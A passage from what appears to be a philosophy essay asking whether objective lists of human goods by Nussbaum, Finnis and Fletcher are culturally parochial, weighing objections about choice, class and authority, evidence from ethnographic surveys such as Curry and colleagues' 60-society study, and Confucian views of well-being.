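The first line is roughly true, but it proves nothing by itself. Someone who rejects a belief merely because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*. For example, Henry Cavendish and Antoine Lavoisier, who did much to work out what water consists of, were both rich Europeans, but water consists of hydrogen and oxygen everywhere.

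There are still historical reasons to be suspicious of the lists. *Who secures women's capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's quest for social justice?* cites the political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, who connects universalism with imperialism and thinks universalists have tended to presume common interests and needs without demonstrating them. Mehta doesn't conclude that universal claims are always ethnocentric. This history is a reason to check a list carefully, but not a reason to reject it.

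The claim that other authors would have written a different list is more serious, because it suggests that the authors chose what to include because of their upbringing, not because of its value. But it isn't enough to discredit the list either. A doctor in Oslo who believes that germs cause disease would have believed something else if she had lived there a thousand years ago. This gives her no reason to doubt her belief, because she can look through a microscope, and what she sees there doesn't depend on how she was raised. By contrast, suppose two sisters grow up apart, in towns with different ways of burying the dead. Each thinks her own town's way is the only decent one, and her only reason is that it seems so to her. If the sisters met, both should become less confident.

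The argument therefore needs both its second and third lines. If authors everywhere would write the same list, their agreement would be some support for it. And it matters much less that other people would have written a different list if something besides the authors' judgments supports this one.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that we lack support for the claim that these goods are good for everyone, not that the claim is false. It would also count against a list from Lagos or Kyoto that rested only on its author's own judgments. And two lists can differ without disagreeing about every item. An author from another culture might add honour and drop play but keep friendship, and her list would give us no reason to doubt that friendship is good for everyone. So critics need to make the charge item by item and say what is parochial about each.

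### Choosing one's own life

The most common complaint about the lists' contents is that they overvalue individual choice. Deveaux (2002), in *Political Morality and Culture*, makes this complaint against Nussbaum. Deveaux agrees that people generally prefer more control over their lives, and that almost all the poor Indian women Nussbaum talked to praised the effects of having more choice. But she denies that Nussbaum has shown choice to be an ultimate good, since it may be only one important good among others.

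This disagreement is mainly about how much weight choice should have, so Nussbaum's conversations don't settle it. A woman may be glad to have more say in her life and still not think it worth a permanent quarrel with her mother. To answer Deveaux, we would have to know what people are willing to give up for the sake of choice, and whether they are right to give it up.

Nussbaum's usual defence is that nobody has to use the opportunities on her list. Deveaux thinks this defence covers less than it seems to, because Nussbaum also says the state should often step in when someone wants to "sign away a major capability in a permanent way". One of Deveaux's examples, taken from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, is an African woman who chooses circumcision after she has had her children. Another is a life of religious devotion in which a person deliberately sacrifices several of the listed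 capabilities.

The religious life is the easier example for Nussbaum. A nun can usually leave her convent, so we can say that she has the opportunities and doesn't use them. The woman in Parekh's example cannot undo her choice. If Nussbaum lets her go ahead, the woman permanently loses something on the list. Stopping her would keep her options open but override her own choice.

D'Amato (2017), in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*, objects both to the weight given to choice and to Sen and Nussbaum's assumption that their liberal humanism is universal, when he thinks it is "actually quite provincial". He wants development workers to promote whichever capabilities a group chooses for itself, even if the group doesn't choose democratically or give everyone's freedom the same importance. He accepts that almost everyone shares the basic liberal-democratic values in some form, but he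 thinks liberal-democratic institutions have belonged almost entirely to well-fed and well-housed people in rich countries.

The difficulty with this proposal is that when a group chooses, some of its members usually choose for the others. If the elders of a village decide that girls don't need schooling, we learn what the elders value, but an objective list theory is about what is good for each person, including each girl.

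Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, agrees that capability theorists must consider each person separately, and so mustn't pursue a collective goal, such as a nation's reputation, without asking how it affects each individual. But she denies that they must care only about choice. For small children they should look mainly at how the children fare, and even competent adults often choose badly out of impulse or habit. A welfare state might also reasonably require its citizens to learn to read, rather than just offer them lessons. So we can insist that individuals are the ones who benefit and still give choice a smaller place than Nussbaum does.

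It would be hard to give choice a smaller place on Nussbaum's own list, because we would have to rewrite the other items too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that practical reason and affiliation run through all the other capabilities. Her central idea is of a dignified free person who works out her way of life together with others and doesn't merely follow them.

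Fletcher is less open to the complaint because his list doesn't include autonomy. Western philosophers also disagree with each other about choice. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon argues that Nussbaum's account doesn't protect autonomy well enough and ends up justifying paternalism. If authors from one culture differ this much, that culture alone can't explain why Nussbaum gives choice so much importance.

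### Dissenters in every culture

Nussbaum replies more directly to people who call her list Western by saying that it doesn't describe how people in the West live. Nussbaum (2014) says that no nation fully meets the list's demands, so she can't simply have copied down American practice. But the charge is about ideals, and people often fail to live up to their ideals.

Nussbaum's better reply is that members of a culture disagree with one another. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum 2012) begins with a line from a story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore, in which a wife called Mrinal writes, "I found myself beautiful as a free human mind." Nussbaum argues that people outside the West have also valued freedom and challenged authority. Mrinal is as Bengali as her husband, so a critic who says that Bengali culture has no place for a wife like her is taking his side in a disagreement between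 Bengalis.

This is good evidence that people outside the West value freedom too. It isn't evidence that freedom benefits everyone, and we can't infer from one character by a famous writer how many Bengali women agreed with her. A critic might add that Tagore knew English literature well, so he is not an independent witness. That may be a fair point about Tagore, but if the critic says the same about every Asian or African who defends freedom, nothing could count against her charge.

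Defenders of a list can make the same mistake in reverse, by attributing every rejection of an item to adaptive preference. If defenders dismiss everyone who disagrees as downtrodden, and critics dismiss everyone who agrees as Westernised, neither side will learn anything from asking people. Both sides should say in advance whose testimony they would accept.

Testimony would be especially useful from people who have known both real independence and a life in which their families made the important decisions. If they regularly preferred the second, and wanted it for their children too, that would strengthen the complaint that the lists overrate choice. The complaint would be weaker if women in restrictive communities wanted more say over their lives even when it would bring them no extra money or safety, and said so when no husband or foreign visitor was listening.

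### Marriage as a test case

Philosophers' lists of basic goods do not always favour the individual who keeps her options open. Finnis left marriage off his list in 1980 but later added it, although a spouse has fewer options than a single person and many educated people in the West now regard marriage as a matter of taste. If Western liberals wrote their lists simply to suit their own tastes, it would be surprising to find marriage on one.

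The addition of marriage may still help the critics in another way. Finnis's judgment changed between 1980 and his postscript of 2011, though marriage didn't become better for people in that time. He is a Catholic, and so were his collaborators Grisez and Boyle. A critic will say that his church's teaching explains the addition better than anything about marriage does. Rejecting marriage as a basic good for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy, so we have to ask whether anything else supports including it.

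Finnis appeals to the evidence of social anthropologists, which would be independent of his church, but how much it supports his view depends on what he means by marriage. If marriage is any recognised union that gives a couple duties to each other and to their children, it is very widespread. But then it might be a local form of friendship combined with the care of children, which is close to what Finnis used to think. He takes marriage to be a lifelong and exclusive union of a man and a woman, whereas many societies have allowed a man to have several wives, and many have allowed easy divorce. The anthropological evidence therefore supports the broad description better than the narrow one that Finnis has put on his list.

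We would also need to know why people value marriage. Families in many places have arranged marriages to gain land, allies or heirs, which shows that marriage is useful but not that it is good in itself. We could use Fletcher's method of comparing lives to consider two couples, one married and one not, who are equally fond of each other, are equally secure and have equally happy children. If people in many societies, including some with little Christian influence, thought that the married couple were better off, Finnis would have support that didn't come from his church. If mostly Catholics thought so, the parochialism charge would succeed against marriage, even though marriage is hardly a liberal item.

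We should use the same test for autonomy and knowledge. The influence of an author's background is much harder to notice when he lists something we also value than when he lists something we don't.

### Learning and achievement

An author's class may affect a list as much as their country does. Aristotle thought that nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour and that philosophers flourish most. A philosopher's argument that philosophers have the best lives needs careful checking because it favours the philosopher's own way of life.

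Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, finds the charge of elitism somewhat unclear. If it means that only people with extraordinary ability can have a good life, she thinks it is fair only against objective list theories that require a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement. None of our three philosophers requires this. Finnis allows that people can pursue knowledge through gossip, and Fletcher doesn't list knowledge at all.

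But a theory can be elitist without making high culture essential. Suppose achievement is good for everyone, and greater achievements benefit a person more. Then someone has to say which achievements are greater. Richard Arneson, whom Badhwar quotes while making a different point, speaks of significant achievement in art, culture or systematic scientific understanding. Compare a professor who publishes a book about Aristotle that four hundred people read with a shepherd who keeps his flock alive through a winter that kills most of his neighbours' sheep. Both did something difficult. If we simply assume the book is the greater achievement, we are being elitist, even though "achievement" sounds like something anyone could have.

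Badhwar holds that well-being is happiness in a worthwhile life. She thinks a worthwhile life requires autonomy, a disposition to think for ourselves about important matters, and reality-orientation, a disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly. She says that everyone capable of well-being can develop these traits. Some people are better at it than others, but some are also naturally more cheerful, and nobody thinks this is a reason to leave happiness out of well-being.

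This is a good reply to the complaint about class, but it makes the complaint about choice harder to answer. A farmer might leave important questions to the elders of his village because, in his experience, they are usually right. He cares about the truth and has a sensible way of finding it. On Badhwar's theory he still seems to lack something, because he doesn't think such matters through for himself, but we might wonder whether that makes him any worse off.

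Another worry about class concerns how philosophers revise their lists. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, Nussbaum and Robeyns both repeatedly present their lists to academic, or at least highly educated, audiences and amend them in response to feedback. This process might easily keep items that only professors value and never consider those that only shepherds value.

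We could test for this by comparing people within each country. If professors in Delhi and Chicago agree with each other about the value of knowledge, and labourers in both cities disagree with them, class explains the disagreement better than culture does. The complaint would be weaker if people with little schooling also valued learning and beauty for their own sake. They might show this by spending time learning old songs or the names of the stars when they had nothing practical to gain. Wanting to send their children to school wouldn't be enough, because schooling also leads to better jobs.

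### Who decides which judgments count

Because Nussbaum thinks some people's preferences are adaptive, she needs a way to decide whose judgments to rely on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two parts of her method. She tests ethical theories against firm intuitions, such as the intuition that rape damages human dignity, and discounts intuitions that people have never tested against competing beliefs. She also gives a supporting role to people's desires, but only to *informed* desires, which people form when others treat them with dignity.

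Alison Jaggar, one of Nussbaum's best-known critics, considers in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006) whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. This could happen because someone has to decide which desires are informed. If Nussbaum decides, and her idea of treating people with dignity already includes most of her list, then the people whose desires she counts will tend to be those who agree with her. Suppose we ask a hundred women about an item and thirty reject it. If we discount those thirty because nobody well informed could reject the item, we had no reason to ask any of the hundred.

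We can avoid this circle by deciding whose answers will count before we hear them. For example, we might choose women who can read, who have had money of their own, and who talk to us without relatives in the room. Then we would have to accept their answers even if we didn't like them.

Nussbaum suggests a test that goes some way towards this. As Deveaux reports it, a rejection of the capabilities should impress us if it comes from women who have experienced all of them, have full information, and are not being intimidated. We can check most of that without knowing what the women think. But Nussbaum adds that they must want to deny these capabilities politically to all women. A woman who has tried all the opportunities on the list, and is sure that one of them does nothing for her, would not meet this condition if she is content for other women to have it. Excluding her may be reasonable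 if we are asking what governments should guarantee, but we should listen to her if we are asking whether the item is good for everyone.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women in a government programme who were asked about the biggest change it had brought to their lives. They immediately answered, "We are cleaner now." These women knew both ways of living, so their approval is better evidence than a guess by someone who knew only one. However, the programme had set out to change what they valued. Nussbaum also says that they answered as if in chorus, so it would be useful to ask them again one at a time.

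Outsiders can claim too much authority even when nobody disputes the value in question. In *Saving Amina*, Jaggar (2005) describes the case of Amina Lawal, whom an Islamic court in northern Nigeria sentenced to death by stoning in 2002 because she was divorced and had had a baby outside marriage. Many thousands of people around the world signed an electronic petition to save her. In May 2003 Ayesha Imam and Sindi Medar-Gould, who represented two Nigerian human rights organisations supporting Lawal, asked people to stop. They said the petition falsely claimed that the execution was imminent, and that it put Lawal in more danger.

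Imam and Medar-Gould agreed with the petitioners that it would be terrible to stone Lawal to death. They disagreed about the facts and about how to help her. So the example is no evidence against listing life or bodily integrity, and may even be slight evidence for it. But it does show that someone who is right about what is good for a person can still be wrong about what to do for her.

Jaggar makes a similar criticism of Nussbaum and of Susan Okin, another liberal feminist philosopher. She thinks their work encourages readers to believe that local traditions are the main cause of poor women's suffering and that Western philosophers should expose them, though she doubts that either would accept this in such simple terms. Jaggar agrees that many non-Western cultures are unjust to women, but she thinks that the global economy, which Western countries dominate, also helps to keep these women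 poor. If she is right, Nussbaum could have a perfect list and still mislead people about why so many women lack the things on it.

Nussbaum might answer that she doesn't rely only on her own authority, because she has developed her list through conversations between people from different cultures. Charusheela (2009), in *Social analysis and the capabilities approach*, starts from one such conversation that she thinks failed, arguing that Nussbaum misread a critique by the Nigerian philosopher Nkiru Nzegwu. One misreading doesn't show much, since philosophers also misread their close colleagues. But Nussbaum needs these conversations to provide support that her own judgment can't, and they won't do so if she misunderstands what people tell her. It would help to know which items she has changed because of objections from outside the West.

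Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or deciding what human rights there are, and that they need public discussion to choose and weigh the relevant capabilities each time. He therefore prefers not to have a single list for every purpose, and he compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum. This is sensible advice about lists that people use as tools, since an official measuring hunger doesn't need to ask whether anyone has time to play. But Finnis and Fletcher are trying to say what is good for people, and a list of that kind can be unfinished even if the goods are the same everywhere, just as chemists kept adding to their list of elements for two centuries although the elements did not change.

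Public discussion also may not solve the problem of authority, because the people with the most power often do most of the talking. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, makes a related objection to Robeyns, who wants communities to choose the relevant capabilities democratically. If people in some society think political participation is unimportant, they will leave it out, and a theory that covers only how to choose can't explain what is wrong with that. Gavran Miloš concludes that we need a list of universally valuable capabilities first. She may be right, but needing a list doesn't show that we have the right one.

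Many people who worry about authority are worried about what officials will do with a list. As Fletcher points out, a thing can be good for you without anyone having permission to force it on you. Badhwar goes further, saying that a theory of well-being doesn't by itself imply that we should promote anyone else's well-being. Only a theory of ethics can do that, and a sensible one will include a warning against being busybodies. We can even judge that a man's life is going badly without telling him so. She adds that forcing good things on people is usually self-defeating because, on her view, such things benefit only those who come to enjoy or approve of them.

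Fletcher can accept all of this, but Nussbaum cannot rely on it. She recommends her list to governments as a basis for their constitutions, so she has to defend the use of state power as well as the items on the list.

We would have more reason to worry about authority if several groups in different countries used the same rules about whose judgments count and came up with very different lists, and less reason if they fixed the rules in advance, worked separately, and mostly agreed.

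### Too thin to guide or too thick to share

Another objection applies to any list, whoever writes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to communitarians, who believe that moral standards are always those of a particular community. They say that a theory for the whole world will either be too vague to be useful or depend on premises that not everyone shares. For example, hardly anyone would deny that people should have good relationships, but that principle won't help a judge decide a case. A rule against discrimination by caste or sexual orientation would help the judge, but many people reject it.

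Nussbaum replies that her list is "thick" but "vague". It is thick because we can use it to identify people who lack a capability, and vague because people who have the capability can decide whether and how to use it. This is a good reply to someone who fears that the list will force everyone to live the same way. But someone who believes that lower castes should not have equal standing objects to their having the opportunity at all.

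Gavran Miloš tries to avoid the dilemma by starting from what is bad for people. She argues that if social isolation is bad for everyone, then affiliation must be a valuable capability for everyone. This approach is promising because people may find it easier to agree about harms, and a relief agency doesn't need a theory of the good life to know what to do about starvation. Sebastian Östlund, whom she discusses, thinks we can rule out some conditions, such as exploitation and physical abuse, without drawing up any list of universal goods. Gavran Miloš replies that if we rule out these conditions everywhere, we already assume that some capabilities matter everywhere.

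That seems right for a few very basic capabilities, but it doesn't support a full list. If isolation is bad for everyone, then everyone needs some company, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs friends. Ines, the retired teacher with pleasant neighbours and no friends, was not isolated. We also can't show in this way that play is good for everyone unless we already agree that a life without play is bad. And people agree less about some of the harms than about others. Gavran Miloš counts systematic exclusion from education as a harm, but people in many societies have kept girls out of school and denied that this harmed them.

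However, an item can give guidance without being controversial, contrary to what the communitarians assume. The principle that every child should have enough food to grow normally gives governments a great deal of guidance, and hardly any parents reject it. We have to look at each item separately, and the result may be different for food, play and voting.

Finnis and Fletcher claim only that the goods on their lists benefit everyone, so they can say that people who reject one are mistaken. Nussbaum can't dismiss disagreement so easily, because she hopes for an overlapping consensus on her list among people with different worldviews.

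A survey could help by asking people about the same item in increasingly specific terms. For affiliation, it might ask first whether everyone should be able to have friends, then whether people should be able to make friends outside their own caste or religion, and then whether the law should protect them when they do. If support always fell sharply once an item was specific enough to require anything of anyone, the communitarians would be right. If some specific demands kept nearly all of their support, the dilemma would not apply to those items.

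### Whether people's own wishes are a safer standard

Judging people's lives by whether they get what they want or feel satisfied, instead of by a list, is open to the same complaints. No philosopher would then have to tell anyone what is good for her, but this is still a theory of well-being, and many of its defenders work in the same universities as Fletcher. If his background discredits his list, their theory is discredited too. They also make each person the final authority on her own good, which gives individual judgment the sort of importance that Deveaux asked Nussbaum to justify.

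What people want depends partly on the society they live in. Nussbaum mentions the influence of habit, fear and the low expectations behind adaptive preferences. A researcher who takes a girl's wishes as a neutral standard may be using the standards of the girl's parents and neighbours.

Badhwar points out that people have different ideas of well-being, and that a government can't have a separate policy for each citizen. So even if it tries to promote everyone's well-being as they themselves see it, it will favour some people's ideas over others'.

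These points show that critics can't escape the parochialism charge just by preferring a different theory. They aren't evidence that any list is correct, and perhaps we should be less confident about both kinds of theory. The desire theorist does have the advantage of making only one claim about what is good for everyone, while Fletcher has to defend six and Finnis at least seven.

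## What surveys of ethnographies show

An ethnography is an account of a people's way of life, usually by someone who has lived among them. Thousands have been written, so philosophers can check a claim that all societies value something. Finnis writes on page 83 that surveys of the anthropological literature entitle us to make "some rather confident assertions" about every human society. He denies that such facts could prove that anything is good. But if he has the facts right, it is harder to believe that his list reflects only the tastes of people like himself.

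### What Finnis claims about every society

He makes about a dozen claims. All societies value human life, accept self-preservation as a proper motive, and forbid killing without some fairly definite justification. They think it good to have children, except in special circumstances. They restrict sex, always prohibiting incest in some form, and show some favour for lasting unions. They teach the young about theoretical matters, such as religion, and practical ones, such as how to avoid danger. They favour cooperation, value justice within the group, and have some idea of property. All know friendship, value play, respect some superhuman power, and treat their dead with rituals quite different from how they dispose of rubbish.

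These claims leave out two of Finnis's seven goods, aesthetic experience and practical reasonableness. He thinks both are good for everyone, but he doesn't say here that every society values them.

Some of the claims are also very easy to satisfy. A society that lets a man kill anyone who insults his brother meets the requirement of a fairly definite justification for killing. The claim that "all know friendship" is weaker than the claim that "all value play", since people can know a thing without valuing it.

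On page 84 Finnis concedes that there seems to be no specific moral rule that everyone accepts, even in theory. He doesn't think this damages his case, because his claims are about the values behind the rules. For example, two peoples can disagree about whether a householder may kill a burglar even though both value human life.

The surveys he relies on are old. His notes cite books by Edward Westermarck (1932), Alexander MacBeath (1952), Morris Ginsberg (1956) and the Edels (1959), and articles by Richard Beis (1964) and Thomas Davitt (1968). He left these notes almost unchanged when he reissued his own book in 2011.

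Although Westermarck defended ethical relativism, according to Finnis he found that the important moral differences between peoples came from their factual and religious beliefs, how much they had reflected, and the conditions they lived in. The one exception was that peoples also differed over how many others they had duties to. A society may therefore value the lives of its own members and care little about anyone else's, which falls short of thinking that life is good for every person.

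Finnis says that the surveys agree with "striking unanimity". But the anthropologist Donald Brown (2017), in *Human Universals (1991)*, says that much of the attention anthropologists gave to universals in the twentieth century, especially in the United States, consisted of denying them or playing them down. Both accounts could be true, since Finnis cites only a few authors, whose agreement doesn't represent the views of anthropologists in general.

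### A list of things with no known exceptions

In *Human Universals*, Brown (1991) collected features of human life to which he knew of no exceptions. A reprint of his list, Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), includes aesthetics, religion, beliefs about death, and affection, but also baby talk and antonyms. According to the introductory note in another reprint, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, the list consists mainly of "surface" features of behaviour and language that ethnographers had noted, and omits anything that most but not all cultures share.

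That standard is demanding, but it tests whether something exists, not whether people value it. "Beliefs, false" is also on the list, and nobody thinks that false beliefs are a basic good. Another compilation, the *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015), includes homicide and rape among the things that some members of every population do, and rules against homicide among the things that every culture has. If we based a list of goods only on what people everywhere do, it would include homicide and rape.

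We also can't tell from Brown's list how many societies anyone examined for each item, or what would have counted as an exception. Brown claims that moral notions such as reciprocity, hospitality and property are universal. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) object that his book contains no data, and they treat these claims as hypotheses that still need testing.

### Coding sixty societies

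Curry and colleagues tested their theory of morality-as-cooperation, according to which morality is a collection of solutions to the problems people face in cooperating. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and predicted that people in every culture would think each one morally good.

Their material came from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. They used a standard random sample of 60 societies from six regions. To be in the sample, a society needs at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and at least one trained ethnographer who stayed more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language.

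They first collected every paragraph that the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", then searched the whole archive using further headings and keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two authors read all of them and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had thought relevant, and all three discussed their disagreements until none remained.

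They ended up with 962 observations, of which 961 were favourable.

| Behaviour | Societies (of 60) with a favourable passage | Favourable passages |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 | 17 |

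In the one unfavourable passage, an ethnographer writes that the Chuuk of Micronesia admire a person who steals openly, because it shows that he isn't afraid of other people's power. Seven other passages report that the Chuuk approve of respecting property. Curry and colleagues conclude that John Locke was wrong to claim that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned by some society.

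For 51 societies, the table shows only that the coders found no suitable passage about fairness, not that the societies are indifferent to it. The more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven values the coders tended to find (the correlation was 0.43). They found only one value each for the Somali and the Khasi, which probably reflects what ethnographers happened to write down more than what these peoples care about.

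The figure of 961 out of 962 is more impressive, but how much it shows depends on how easily the coders could have got a different result. Their instructions let them record approval whenever a text merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights". If an ethnographer writes that property rights in land pass from mother to daughter, he may only be describing who gets the land. A coder could still count the sentence as evidence that the people he studied think it right to respect property, even though "rights" is the ethnographer's word and we don't know what word they used.

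The coders also disagreed quite often before they talked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the third coder's agreement with the authors was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property, and only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. The last figure is low because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind, whereas the authors wanted only cases where sharing settled or prevented a dispute. Clearing up such a misunderstanding is reasonable, but two of the three people in the discussion had proposed the theory, and the published counts date from after it. Still, the coders disagreed only about whether a passage belonged in the count, never about whether it was favourable or unfavourable.

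Another worry is that the theory can accommodate most exceptions. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn one kind of cooperation when it gets in the way of another. They suggest, plausibly, that among the Chuuk admiration for boldness outweighed respect for property. But in a comment published with the paper, the psychologists Smith and Kurzban mention the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they think has nothing to do with cooperation and causes great suffering. Curry and colleagues reply that people may see the cow as a member of the family, a symbol of the group, or deserving of gratitude. If protecting a cow can qualify as cooperation with kin, it is difficult to think of a rule that would count against the theory.

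The societies in the survey may not all be independent cases. If three neighbouring peoples learned a custom from the same missionaries, they provide only one case of its invention. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*. The sample of 60 reduces it, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence remains and that societies outside the sample might provide counterexamples. They found no significant differences between regions, but with only about ten societies in each, they were unlikely to detect any but large differences.

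Alfano, Cheong and Curry have since extended the approach to more societies by using a computer to read the texts. The larger sample should help, but the method can't recover what no ethnographer wrote down, and a computer is no better able than a human coder to distinguish the ethnographer's words from his hosts' ideas.

The gap in age between this evidence and Finnis's is also smaller than it looks. Curry and colleagues used a more systematic method than the older surveys did, but many of the ethnographies they read are just as old. Half of their sources date from 1967 or earlier.

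### Finnis's goods one at a time

There is good evidence that people everywhere value life, but mainly in the modest sense that they expect a reason for killing. Curry and colleagues didn't test this, because killing wasn't one of their seven topics. Their codebook counts avenging a relative's death as a way of helping one's kin, and going to war to defend one's group as a way of helping the group. They also cite earlier studies by other researchers that found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and that 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate. None of this contradicts Finnis, who claims only that societies want a fairly definite justification for killing.

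Sociability has the best support of the seven. The coders found approval of helping kin, helping the group and returning favours in more than two-thirds of the sample, and no disapproval anywhere. In one of the earlier studies, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures. These findings support Finnis's case because he thinks sociability begins with a minimum of peace and harmony between people.

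The evidence is weaker for friendship, the one good that all three of our philosophers list. The codebook gives "friendships, alliances, and coalitions" as one example of helping one's group, alongside working in a team and adopting local customs. A passage about two villages that joined forces against a third would therefore get the same code as a passage about two old women who liked each other's company. The coders also found a great deal of praise for sharing, but often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, neighbours or friends. The figure of 44 societies therefore covers more than friendship, and getting a figure for friendship alone would require going back to the paragraphs.

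Finnis's evidence for knowledge is that all societies educate their young in more than practical matters. But parents may teach a girl the names of her ancestors so that she can marry well, not because they think she is better off simply for knowing them. Curry and colleagues found passages about honesty and truth-telling but left them for later research. Even those passages might not have been strong evidence, since people can want their neighbours to tell the truth without being interested in knowledge for its own sake.

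None of the later surveys tested play either. This is unsurprising, because the archive's indexers define "Ethics" with examples such as honesty, loyalty, industry and courage, and an ethnographer's chapter on wrestling or string games would probably be under another heading. The lack of findings about play is therefore no evidence against it. In his postscript, Finnis redescribes this good as skilful performance for its own sake, in work as well as in games. Examples of this would be easier to find, such as a potter who takes more trouble over a jar than anyone needs her to, but we would have to rule out that she hopes for a better price.

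Surveys of ethnographies offer little evidence on aesthetic experience beyond its place on Brown's list. The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the 2019 paper, points out that people can admire a ritual for its beauty as well as for the respect it expresses. That is a good reason to look for evidence, but the coders had no category for beauty.

The charge of parochialism most concerns practical reasonableness, but the evidence about that good is thin. The coders found approval of deference to superiors in 35 societies, and earlier researchers found that most cultures teach their children obedience. Neither finding shows whether these peoples value directing their own lives, since a woman who defers to her aunt may have decided for herself that her aunt usually knows best. Wong asked whether the seven kinds of cooperation leave any room for autonomy. The authors replied that a fulfilling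 life may require some autonomy, but that only cooperative values are moral ones, so they had no reason to look for it.

Religion is on Brown's list and in the other compilation, and none of the critics disputes that it is very widespread. It is harder to know what coders have counted as religion. According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, which concerns beliefs about supernatural punishment in 15 cultures, databases of coded ethnographies have missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. Some coding schemes, for instance, recognise a moralising god only if it is also the creator, so a people who believe that their dead grandparents punish thieves would seem to have no belief in supernatural punishment. Even where a religious practice is clearly present, people may make offerings to a spirit to avoid trouble, whereas Finnis's account requires them to think that harmony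 with such a power is worth having.

Finnis's claim about the dead may be his safest, though it isn't backed by a count of cultures. In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks whether there is any culture where people don't care what happens to the corpse of a loved one. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses are a danger to public health. That would explain why people dispose of corpses, but not why they treat them so differently from rubbish, which can also spread disease. Funerals don't belong to any one good on Finnis's list, though, because they might express affection, religion or a fear of ghosts.

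The coders left out sexual morality, so their counts can't be used to assess marriage, the good that Finnis added later. In their reply, the authors conjecture that people approve of lasting unions because couples cooperate in raising children. If they are right, people may value the children's upbringing rather than marriage itself.

### Praise is not the same as benefit

A basic good has to benefit the person who has it. Even perfect coding wouldn't show that people see such a benefit, because the coders recorded moral approval, looking for behaviour that people described as right, virtuous or a duty. Villagers may praise a young man who dies defending their village without thinking that dying was good for him. Likewise, praise for helping kin doesn't show that anyone thinks the helper's own life goes better. Curry and colleagues draw much the same distinction in their reply to Wong, saying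 that the most fulfilling life would involve achieving all of one's goals, only some of which are moral.

It is also unclear whether people value these things for their own sake. Bloom complains that we never learn why people think the seven behaviours are moral. The authors' theory is that such behaviour spread because it was useful. This doesn't show that kinship and friendship are only useful, because an explanation of how people came to have an attitude isn't a description of the attitude. Natural selection may explain why a father loves his daughter, but he doesn't love her as a means of spreading his genes. Wong suggests that people may have evolved to find relationships satisfying for their own sake because this helps them cooperate.

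The survey also provides little evidence about how much weight societies gave each value, because the coders could record only whether a value was present. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies shared the same values but ranked them differently, with family coming before the group in some and after it in others. They found 18 further passages in which two of the values conflicted, including nine in which family conflicted with group. This fits Finnis's view that the basic goods have no fixed order, but Curry and colleagues didn't measure the rankings.

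A coder who wanted to know what people think is good for a person could search the same archive for blessings, curses and laments. When people bless a newborn child, they wish her what they think would make her life go well, rather than telling her what her duties are. If they wish her many sons and fat cattle, we still have to ask whether they value these for their own sake or for what they bring. But if they also wish her friends, songs and a long old age, and mourn for people who died without them, that would be better evidence for a list of basic goods than passages about respecting property.

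## What Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, African and Andean accounts include and leave out

The second line of the parochialism charge is that authors from another culture would have written a different list. Some peoples have left whole accounts of how to live well, in books or in sayings that others later wrote down. These accounts help us assess the claim because they describe much of what their authors think a good life includes.

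Few Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, African or Andean thinkers wrote lists of goods, so we have to work out the items. A good that a tradition prizes may already be on one of our three lists under another name, or it may be missing from all of them. The tradition may also reject a good that is on one of the lists. Fletcher can add a good he hadn't considered, but if thoughtful people have considered one of his goods and decided they are better off without it, he has to explain why they are wrong.

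In 2016, three years after he published his own list, Fletcher edited *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Well-Being*, which has chapters on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism as well as on Plato and Aristotle. It has no chapters on African or Andean thought.

### Confucian virtue, family and joy

Confucius lived from 551 to 479 BCE, and his followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*. In *Confucianism and the Philosophy of Well-Being*, Kim (2020) bases his account of early Confucian well-being on virtues that benefit both the person and her community, rituals that strengthen family and communal ties, gradual progress towards becoming a sage, and joy.

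Fletcher's list includes virtue, pleasure and happiness, but the Confucians connect them more closely than he does. Tan (2025), in *A Mencian approach to well being for medical education*, describes the joy that interested Mencius, a later Confucian, as a shared delight in benefiting others while cultivating one's own virtue. Someone who enjoys a good dinner alone has pleasure, but not this kind of joy. Fletcher could treat this joy as pleasure and virtue occurring together, but he would then have to say whether the combination is worth more than the two separately.

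Family roles are harder to find on the lists. *Filial Piety and Ritual* (Yang 2019) concentrates on filial piety, the reverence and obedience that children show their parents. Yang doubts that it is a form of friendship, because parent and child are not equals, and prefers the philosopher Philip Ivanhoe's view that filial piety responds to the love and care that parents give. Ivanhoe thinks the living being that Frankenstein created owed Frankenstein nothing, because he neglected it. A child can, however, owe filial piety to adoptive parents.

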